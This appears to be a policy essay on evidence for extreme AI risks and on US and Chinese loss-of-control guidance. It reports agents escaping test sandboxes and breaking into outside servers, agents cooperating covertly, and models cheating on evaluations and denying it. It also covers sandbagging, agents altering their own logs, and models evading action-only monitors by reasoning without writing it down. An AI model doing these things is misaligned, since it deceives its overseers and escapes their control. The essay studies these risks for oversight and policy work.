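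NIST had a decent reason for the rule. Advice about dangers that nobody understands may be useless, and most of the profile's readers will never train a frontier model. The AI RMF's general instructions also still apply to risks the profile omits. But in the same passage NIST calls the science of AI measurement and safety "generally immature," so some evidence is missing because the tools for measuring risk are poor.

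### What a clean record proves

An evaluator runs a model n times and never sees it fail. If the chance of failure in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model never fails in n independent tests, statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such experiments. The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05.

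| Clean trials | Highest failure rate left open |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 0.3 percent bound is an upper limit. The true failure rate could well be zero, but 1,000 trials without a failure are too few to tell the two rates apart. At 0.3 percent, a company whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day would have 30,000 failures a day. An evaluator running 1,000 tests a day would need more than eight years to lower the bound to one in a million.

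The first row of the table corresponds to a real case. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Yet nine successful missions are compatible with a loss rate of more than one in four flights.

What counts as a trial also matters. In a test of whether a model refuses a dangerous request, one prompt is one trial. For a catastrophe, a more natural trial is one developer operating frontier models for one year. Ten developers operating for three years without a catastrophe would supply thirty trials, and that record would be compatible with any annual risk per developer from zero to nearly 10 percent. The argument that AI must be safe because nothing terrible has happened yet rests on about that much evidence.

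### When the model changes

The calculation assumes that p is the same in every trial. For example, if five successive models each have 200 clean runs, pooling the runs gives 1,000 trials and a bound of 0.3 percent. If only the runs on the newest model count, the bound is 1.5 percent. The next model has no bound because nobody has tested it.

Pooling would do no harm if each model were at least as safe as the one before. With extreme risks, a newer model is quite likely to be less safe, because the older one may have been harmless only because it lacked the ability to do harm. A model that can't break into a server will produce a clean record over any number of trials, but that record is no evidence of safety for a successor that can. Palisade's replication experiment showed how much can change in nine months. NIST acknowledges in the AI RMF that a risk may be latent at one stage and increase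 as systems evolve. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concludes that rapid progress has outpaced several of the methods developers use to manage risk.

It is also doubtful that test runs are independent. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a thousand runs on similar prompts may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trials. Agents can also influence one another. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before the Hugging Face intrusion.

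Finally, the trials may not match the conditions of actual use. Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch, so the successful flights had never tested the rubber seals at that temperature. Similarly, AI models can often distinguish tests from actual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment as a result.

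### Threat models and capability tests

When a type of disaster has no recorded cases, analysts can still break it into parts, some of which leave evidence. They usually begin with threat modelling, the method behind the threat profiles in NIST's AI 800-1. They list the steps that lead to the harm, note what currently blocks each one, and specify an observation that would show that a block was gone. For loss of control, which may involve no attacker, the analysis starts with the system's permissions.

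Risks with no incident history are hard to measure well. Stix and colleagues collected loss-of-control scenarios in 2025, but 70 percent were too vague for them to estimate a cost. Even a good threat model contains no probabilities, and it covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of.

Capability tests check whether a model can perform a step in the threat model. Evaluators choose a task that stands in for the step, decide in advance what score would be worrying, try to get the model's best performance, and repeat the test for each new model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities among others. This kind of evidence can be gathered before any incident occurs, and developers have acted on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies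 added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The scores can be too high or too low. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five frontier models AISI tested on cyber tasks had cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms during an evaluation, makes it look less capable, and researchers have also seen it in experiments. For extreme risks, a score that is too low is the worse mistake.

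A correct score may still predict behavior poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Researchers can discover such a gap in chatbots by watching real conversations, but nobody can responsibly carry out the last step of an extreme risk's threat model to check whether earlier tests predicted it.

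### Expert judgment

If no experiment can measure a risk, an organization can ask experts to estimate it. In a structured version, the organizer breaks the question into the most specific quantities possible and asks each expert privately for a best guess and a range. The organizer also asks test questions with known answers to check whose ranges are reliable. The experts then see one another's reasons and revise their estimates, and the organizer combines them, perhaps giving more weight to experts who did well on the test questions.

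*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 study for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used a less formal method. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, and combined the interviews with a literature review and internal analysis to assess how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems was likely to change. Interviews of this kind identify mechanisms well but don't produce a probability that can be used in a calculation.

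Unlike most expert judgments about AI risk, the study's forecast could be checked within months. AISI later tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." The forecast was therefore right about the direction but underestimated the speed for some properties. This is only one case, and the same institute made and checked the forecast, but it suggests that experts who expect things to get worse aren't necessarily exaggerating.

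The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes capability forecasts, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. Readers will be able to score all of these in a few years. They can't score an expert's estimate of a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, because either outcome would be consistent with it.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

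Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by breaking them into steps. They pick a starting event and estimate how often it occurs, then estimate how likely each later step is given that the earlier ones have happened. They multiply these figures along each path to an accident, add up the results for all the paths, and carry the uncertainty in the estimates through to the total.

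Here is a much simplified version for one path, in which an AI agent at a company copies itself and at least one copy survives. One figure comes from Palisade's 2026 experiment, and the rest are invented.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unapproved internet access | 4 times a year | 4 times a year |
| It starts copying itself without instruction | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
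| The copying succeeds (Palisade) | 81% | 81% |
| Operators fail to find every copy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| **A copy survives** | **about 1 in 300,000 a year** | **about 1 in 60 a year** |

The two results differ by a factor of 5,000. If the law set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, neither the company nor a regulator could show whether the company complied. Palisade's figure is also less reliable than it looks in the table, because it comes from a few dozen attempts on undefended servers.

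The exercise is still worth doing because it shows which uncertainties most affect the estimate. Improving the 81 percent figure would hardly change the result, since it can't rise above 100. A good study of whether agents copy themselves without instruction could narrow the range by a factor of up to 100. Without the exercise, a company might spend its testing budget on the hacking step, which is easier to test.

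Reactor operators work with a known design and have long experience with its pumps and valves, but AI developers have nothing comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior. Until they can, the main danger of a probabilistic assessment is that an executive will read only the overall result and not the table behind it.

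### What precursor incidents can show

A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps that lead to a disaster. Before a seal failure destroyed Challenger, engineers had found damage to the same kind of seal on earlier shuttle flights that landed safely. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments and acted against outsiders are precursors to loss of control. To use such events as evidence, an analyst identifies which steps of the threat model each one reached, which safeguards failed and which one stopped it, then counts how often each step occurs.

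Precursors are very good evidence that a step is possible. After July 2026, no developer could reasonably assign zero probability to an agent reaching the internet from an isolated test. Precursors also show which safeguard to repair. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident in AISI's own testing, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed how it designs them.

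Near misses are poor evidence about the steps that did not happen. If agents have escaped ten times and never caused lasting harm on a large scale, the formula for clean trials, with n = 10, still allows a chance as high as 26 percent that the next escape will cause such harm. People can therefore draw opposite lessons from the same near miss. Optimists point to the last safeguard, which held, and pessimists to the others, which failed. They disagree about whether the last safeguard would hold against a more capable model, which they can't determine from the near miss.

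Counts of precursor incidents are also hard to interpret, because a rise in reports might come from more dangerous models, more use of the same models, or better detection. To tell these causes apart, an analyst needs to know how many runs took place and how thorough the monitoring was, and developers rarely publish either.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Most of this evidence depends on noticing when a model misbehaves. AI agents work too fast for people to check every action, so developers commonly use another AI model as a monitor. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes as it works, or both. Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable.

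A fall in monitorability weakens even a perfect record. Let d be the share of failures that the monitor detects. A clean record of n runs then limits only the failures that would have been detected, so the bound on the true rate becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If a monitor catches 90 percent of failures and detects none in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.33 percent. If a new model reduces detection to 30 percent, the same record gives an upper bound of 1 percent. If nobody knows the detection rate, the record gives no bound.

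AISI's December 2026 results suggest that d is falling for some kinds of behavior. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. The best earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. A monitor that relies on written reasoning cannot check how a model solved such problems.

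In another test, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. Because the researchers had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to escape, the result measures its ability to escape undetected, not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

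In the same study, however, the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated sequence of actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A catastrophe would probably take many steps, so monitors may remain effective against the worst outcomes for longer than against minor ones. But the mathematics result suggests that models will need to write down less and less of a plan.

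Poor monitoring also affects what people learn after an incident. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts understanding an incident as part of oversight, alongside tracking agents while they work. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that some agents tried to alter their own activity logs, although their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases. If monitoring gets worse while models become more capable, the number of recorded incidents could fall as the danger rises, and the risk would seem less worthy of inclusion each year under NIST's evidence rule.

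### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, arguing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science." Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues cite these and similar statements as examples of a call for evidence-based AI policy, and argue against the form it usually takes.

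Serious arguments support the call. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. The factor of 5,000 in the example above tends to support their argument. Martin Casado, an investor, wants regulators to establish how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems before they depart from existing rules. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argue that "highly committal" policies in particular should require strong evidence. A strict rule aimed at the wrong danger would burden everyone and might be hard to repeal.

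Casper and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers carry out and document their work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 process goals, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

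One strong argument against requiring a high standard of proof before regulating is that it discourages companies from producing that proof. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers in their products, because an opponent could use the document in court. If legislators wait for documented dangers before they act, companies have a second reason not to document any, or not to look for them.

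The paper is less convincing when it compares the call for evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Research linking smoking to cancer was already strong when a doctor told Congress in 1965 that more was needed. Evidence on AI catastrophes is thin, and someone can say so in good faith. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the researchers' argument wrong. The ozone layer is a better precedent for Casper and colleagues, because scientists predicted the damage first, and the prediction led people to check for it.

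The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group also supports a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the law should require these measures. Registration costs a developer little. Independent assessments cost more, and they could also lead to "information capture," in which regulated companies gain influence through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Neither camp discusses this risk much, but *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US agencies, draws on earlier work about it. An agency that demands more documents from developers needs staff who can read them critically.

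The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. The report deliberately recommends no policy. The dilemma is most acute for substantive rules about extreme risks, because it might take a catastrophe to convince everyone. Process rules avoid much of this dilemma, but they don't settle when a legislature has enough evidence to impose a limit.

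A framework can at least cover risks that have not yet caused an incident. Barrett and colleagues propose guidance that an auditor can check even when a risk's probability and consequences have not been measured, because the auditor checks whether the developer has documented a specific practice for identifying or reducing the risk. NIST could similarly revise its evidence rule to include a risk once there is a specific threat model for it and tests show that models can perform some of the steps. Based on AISI's component tests, autonomous replication would have qualified by the summer of 2025, a year before agents broke into Hugging Face.

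## Loss-of-control language in US federal guidance, 2023 to 2026

For about fifteen months, the US government required developers of the largest AI models to report to it, and it described those models partly by their potential to escape human control. President Biden created the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, and published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

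### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." A model with these capabilities met the definition even if its developer added safeguards.

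This wording is narrower than loss of control. It covers a model that hides what it is doing, but not one that openly ignores an instruction to stop or one that people depend on too heavily to switch off. The wording could also mean either that the model evades oversight or that a person uses the model to evade it. Still, it comes closer to defining the danger than any earlier US text discussed here.

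Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of model weights, and their red-team test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Until the Commerce Department set another rule, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which probably no model had reached in 2023. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³.

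Biden told NIST to write guidance on red-team testing. Until NIST finished it, companies had to report to the federal government the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation." This binding federal requirement therefore covered autonomous replication, which NIST does not name in the AI RMF or the Generative AI Profile.

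Biden's order required companies to report only the results they already had. It did not require them to test for self-replication, and it set no result at which they had to stop. The Commerce Department began demanding reports by January 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. NIST's misuse guidance, AI 800-1, excluded accidents, so it offered little help to developers worried that a model might evade control on its own.

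### The AI Safety Institute and the memoranda of 2024

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST. The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to models before and after release. Late that year it and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. AI development matters for loss of control because a model that can do AI research could help build successors that nobody has properly checked. The tests measured what the models could do and did not establish whether either would resist correction.

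OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, covered the government's own use of AI. It set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, including systems that control dams or electrical grids, and required agencies to stop using systems that did not meet them. Agencies had to identify decisions that a system must not make without extra human oversight. Where a person could not step in immediately, the system needed "an appropriate fail-safe."

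OMB wrote M-24-10 with ordinary failures in mind. The memo's definition of risk concerned the fairness, safety, lawfulness and similar qualities of decisions made with AI, and did not mention a system escaping its operators' control. A fail-safe on a dam's software would still help if the software stopped responding to commands for any reason, but it would have no effect on a model still in training at a private company. M-24-10 did not cover such a model unless the company was building it for an agency.

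Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. The memorandum assigned nuclear and radiological testing to the Energy Department, which partly explains why NIST's public guidance has so little on those weapons. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

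The word "malicious" fits loss of control poorly. A system could keep copying itself because its instructions were careless, without any malice on its part or its operators'. But the memorandum covered what a model could do on its own, and it allowed the institute to add other risks to the list. By the end of 2024, federal officials had named evasion of control and self-replication as dangers and ordered some related testing, but they had not published limits on these dangers or a method for assessing them.

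### What the Trump administration removed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting duty. The revoking order also put Biden's national security memoranda under review. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and told OMB to revise M-24-10. He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made American dominance in AI the goal of policy. Unlike Biden's order, the new one does not list dangerous capabilities.

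In March 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent members of the institute's research consortium a revised cooperation agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to contribute, and had added a request to prioritize reducing ideological bias. This is the clearest case of officials deleting the word "safety," but it is weaker evidence about how they treat extreme risks, because "AI safety" in a consortium of more than 200 organizations covered much more than loss of control.

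Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The list omits evasion of control and self-replication, although "such as" leaves room for them. Lutnick also asked CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior," but only in AI systems from foreign adversaries, so his request did not explicitly cover hidden objectives in American models.

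The word "demonstrable" may have mattered more than the new name. In mid-2025 it favored dangers that evaluators already knew how to test for, much as NIST's evidence rule had done in the Generative AI Profile. After the incidents of 2026, it no longer gives CAISI a good reason to leave out loss of control. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly demonstrated an important step toward loss of control, and CAISI could test for such behavior without changing its mission.

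### Oversight, control research and testing after the revocation

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum merges rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, "high-impact AI." Its title refers to accelerating the federal use of AI, but the change would make little difference to an engineer at a federal dam. Agencies must still test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them afterward and provide human oversight. OMB also still requires the fail-safe, but now only when practicable.

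Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the strongest evidence against calling the whole period a retreat. One section of the plan, which is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood". It recommends a research program on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), "AI control systems" and resistance to attack. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead the program with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

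The plan's reason for this work is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake, so better control would let the government use more AI. A safety researcher might instead want to prevent a catastrophe. This difference need not affect the science, since a technique for detecting hidden objectives works equally well for either purpose. But it could affect which questions get funded, because an agency that wants usable systems has less reason to study ones it would never deploy.

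In the plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the AI RMF. It did not ask NIST to drop catastrophic risks or to add loss of control.

The slides from NIST's March 2026 briefing are the best public account of what CAISI does in practice. CAISI's five stated focus areas concern the adoption of American AI, its secure deployment, its protection from adversaries, international policy, and competition with China. None of the 28 slides contains the phrase "loss of control," but some of the testing they describe is relevant to it. In one project, CAISI built a replica of a Google office suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether attackers could use hidden instructions to hijack an AI agent working in it. CAISI also built a system that searches automatically for stronger attacks, because fixed tests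 often make models look more robust than they are.

A hijacked agent is still under somebody's control, so this work is mainly about misuse. CAISI's research on agents that cheat in evaluations is more relevant to loss of control, because nobody asked the agents to cheat. CAISI also asked the public how to secure AI agents and received about 400 submissions. It asked about ways to "constrain and monitor" what an agent can access in its deployment environment, which the careful reviewer in the earlier coding agent example would also want to know. However, limits on deployed systems would not have applied in the worst incidents of 2026.

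### "Super intelligence" and the White House accord

Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 renamed AI "super intelligence" but uses the existing statutory definition of AI, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives, so it includes hiring tools as well as frontier models. Unlike Biden's term "dual-use foundation model," it does not single out dangerous systems.

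The order could still lead to substantive change. Dickey notes that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence." If the definition is based on what a system can do, Congress could use it to write rules for frontier models. Wiley expects the proposal to be in line with Kratsios's September 23 speech at the United Nations, in which he promoted American work on model testing and cybersecurity and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

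On the same day as the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not on the list. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general.

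The accord asks each company for four layers of control. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, gives the fullest account of the wording:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
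- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord addresses loss of control again, though apparently without using the phrase, which neither Mascellino nor Webindia123 attributes to it. Webindia123 mentions the risk of "losing control," but in its own description of what executives had warned about before the meeting. The accord's term is "alignment," which is broader than the deception in Biden's definition. Its clause on unintended access describes the 2026 incidents almost exactly. The monitoring also applies during training, so a company can't exempt a research model by arguing that it has no customers.

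For misuse, the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same areas as CAISI's mission. Radiological and nuclear weapons are missing again.

The companies did not agree to stop anything. If a monitor discovered that a model had broken into an outside server, the accord would require the company to fix the problem, but not to pause training while it did so. The accord also depends heavily on executives listening to their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from auditors could help, provided its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

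### Did the substance change, or the vocabulary?

The wording nearest to loss of control changed from document to document, and so did the people it bound.

| Document | Nearest wording | Who has a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | "evasion of human control or oversight"; "self-replication or propagation" | Developers, to report |
| M-24-10 (March 2024) | "an appropriate fail-safe" | Agencies using AI |
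| National security memorandum (October 2024) | "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | The AI Safety Institute, to seek voluntary tests |
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | A fail-safe, when practicable | Agencies using AI |
| CAISI's mission (June 2025) | "demonstrable risks" | CAISI, to evaluate models |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | "AI control systems" | Nobody; it recommends research |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Alignment; unintended access | Nobody; companies volunteer |

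The federal government retreated on the reporting duty, which was the only item in the table that bound private developers and which no later document replaced. It mostly did not retreat on its own use of AI, because OMB kept the main safeguards. On testing, the extent of the retreat varied by danger. CAISI continued the institute's work on cyber, chemical and biological misuse under a new name. Its stated mission no longer included questions about what a model might do on its own, but research on agents continued to address them.

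If Executive Order 14110 had still been in force, its reporting duty would have covered the research model involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, provided the model was above the computing threshold. OpenAI would have had to tell the government that it was training the model, even though the company never meant to release it, and to share its test results on the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Officials might then have known in the spring that a model with strong hacking skills existed. But the order did not require OpenAI to watch its test runs or to report that agents had reached the internet.

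Under the accord, the same company should monitor the model during training, have outsiders check the monitoring, and report failures to its board, but it need not tell the government. Biden's order gave officials information without requiring controls. The accord's approach might have helped more in this incident, because monitoring failed and warnings did not reach the right people. However, a company that ignores the accord breaks no law, and outsiders may not find out.

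Federal guidance also moved away from loss-of-control language for less time than the change of president suggests. Officials dropped most of that language in early 2025 and restored some of it as a research goal that July. In September 2026 they signed a commitment to monitor alignment, but they have not restored any legal force.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration has consistently argued that Biden's rules put an important industry at risk. In the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump described revoking "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry." *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet for a June 2026 order, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful." Lutnick made a different complaint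 when he renamed the institute, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

Only a few companies were large enough that they had to report, and they kept releasing stronger models while the order was in force, so the charge of paralysis is hard to support. Critics argued more persuasively that using the Defense Production Act to demand safety test results stretched a law Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defense. That argument supports passing a new statute, but the administration did not propose one to replace the reporting requirement.

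Lutnick's complaint has some merit. Biden's officials used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" for work on discrimination, false content and weapons, so a president who objected to some of that work had reason to distrust the label. But a test for self-replication has no political content, and the duty to disclose its results ended along with the material the administration disliked.

By September 2026 the administration was defending self-regulation as a policy. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding," compared it to a constitution and, according to Mascellino, said AI firms should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies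 were "accepting responsibility."

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start." The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," which is plainer language than the government used with the public.

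In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), the policy analyst James Görgen makes the sharpest criticism, objecting that the accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. He also says it hands audits to the companies' own boards. This is somewhat unfair, since the accord calls for an independent outside auditor, though the company chooses the auditor and the auditor reports to the company. Görgen adds that OpenAI's agents had accessed Commerce Department websites earlier in the year. The department, which houses CAISI, was thus among the outsiders affected, but the accord would not entitle it to a report.

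Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, five days after the signing. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks among its members. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for. A recommendation that developers report escapes and unintended intrusions to a public agency would go beyond both the accord and Biden's order.

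## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September since 2024, adding more language about loss of control each time. American officials dropped such language over the same period, then restored some of it. The framework has no more legal force than the AI RMF, but it names loss of control, which the AI RMF does not.

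### Who writes it, and what force it has

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main Chinese regulator for online services, data and AI, guides work on the framework, and TC260 publishes it. The national computer emergency response center organized the drafting of version 2.0, according to a translated CAC statement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of version 3.0, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology center among the drafters. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of version 2.0, so companies that would have to obey any later rules also helped describe the risks.

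Geopolitechs calls the framework a "toolbox" and not a new hard law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), agrees that version 3.0 is not mandatory but calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. That gives it somewhat more weight than "voluntary" suggests.

The framework also guides the development of technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of them, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

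### Version 1.0: AI that becomes uncontrollable "in the future"

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists risks, matches each to countermeasures, and ends with guidelines for developers, service providers and users. The last risk listed is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future." TC260 describes an AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans." The English text says "there is a risk" of this. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, words it more cautiously, saying such a future cannot be ruled out.

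TC260 named autonomous replication, which NIST had not done in the AI RMF or the Generative AI Profile. The passage is weaker as a definition because it doesn't specify whether one of the five listed items is enough or all must occur. Engineers can observe a model copying itself, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness. TC260 also placed the entry under ethical risks, alongside discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order.

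In its closing table, TC260 lists only one technical countermeasure for uncontrollable AI, which is that systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have emergency controls. This measure is poorly suited to the danger. A power company could use such controls to switch off a faulty system, but they would not help with a research model that escapes from a developer's test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because that model had not yet been deployed in any sector. Two other provisions have similar gaps. TC260 asks service providers, but not developers, to report safety incidents promptly to the authorities. It also tells developers to test models in sandbox simulations but does not tell them to check that the sandbox can contain the model.

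One instruction would help with loss of control, although the table does not link the two. Under this instruction, users in key sectors should avoid relying completely on AI for decisions and should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. For example, a hospital would keep some staff who can schedule operating rooms by hand.

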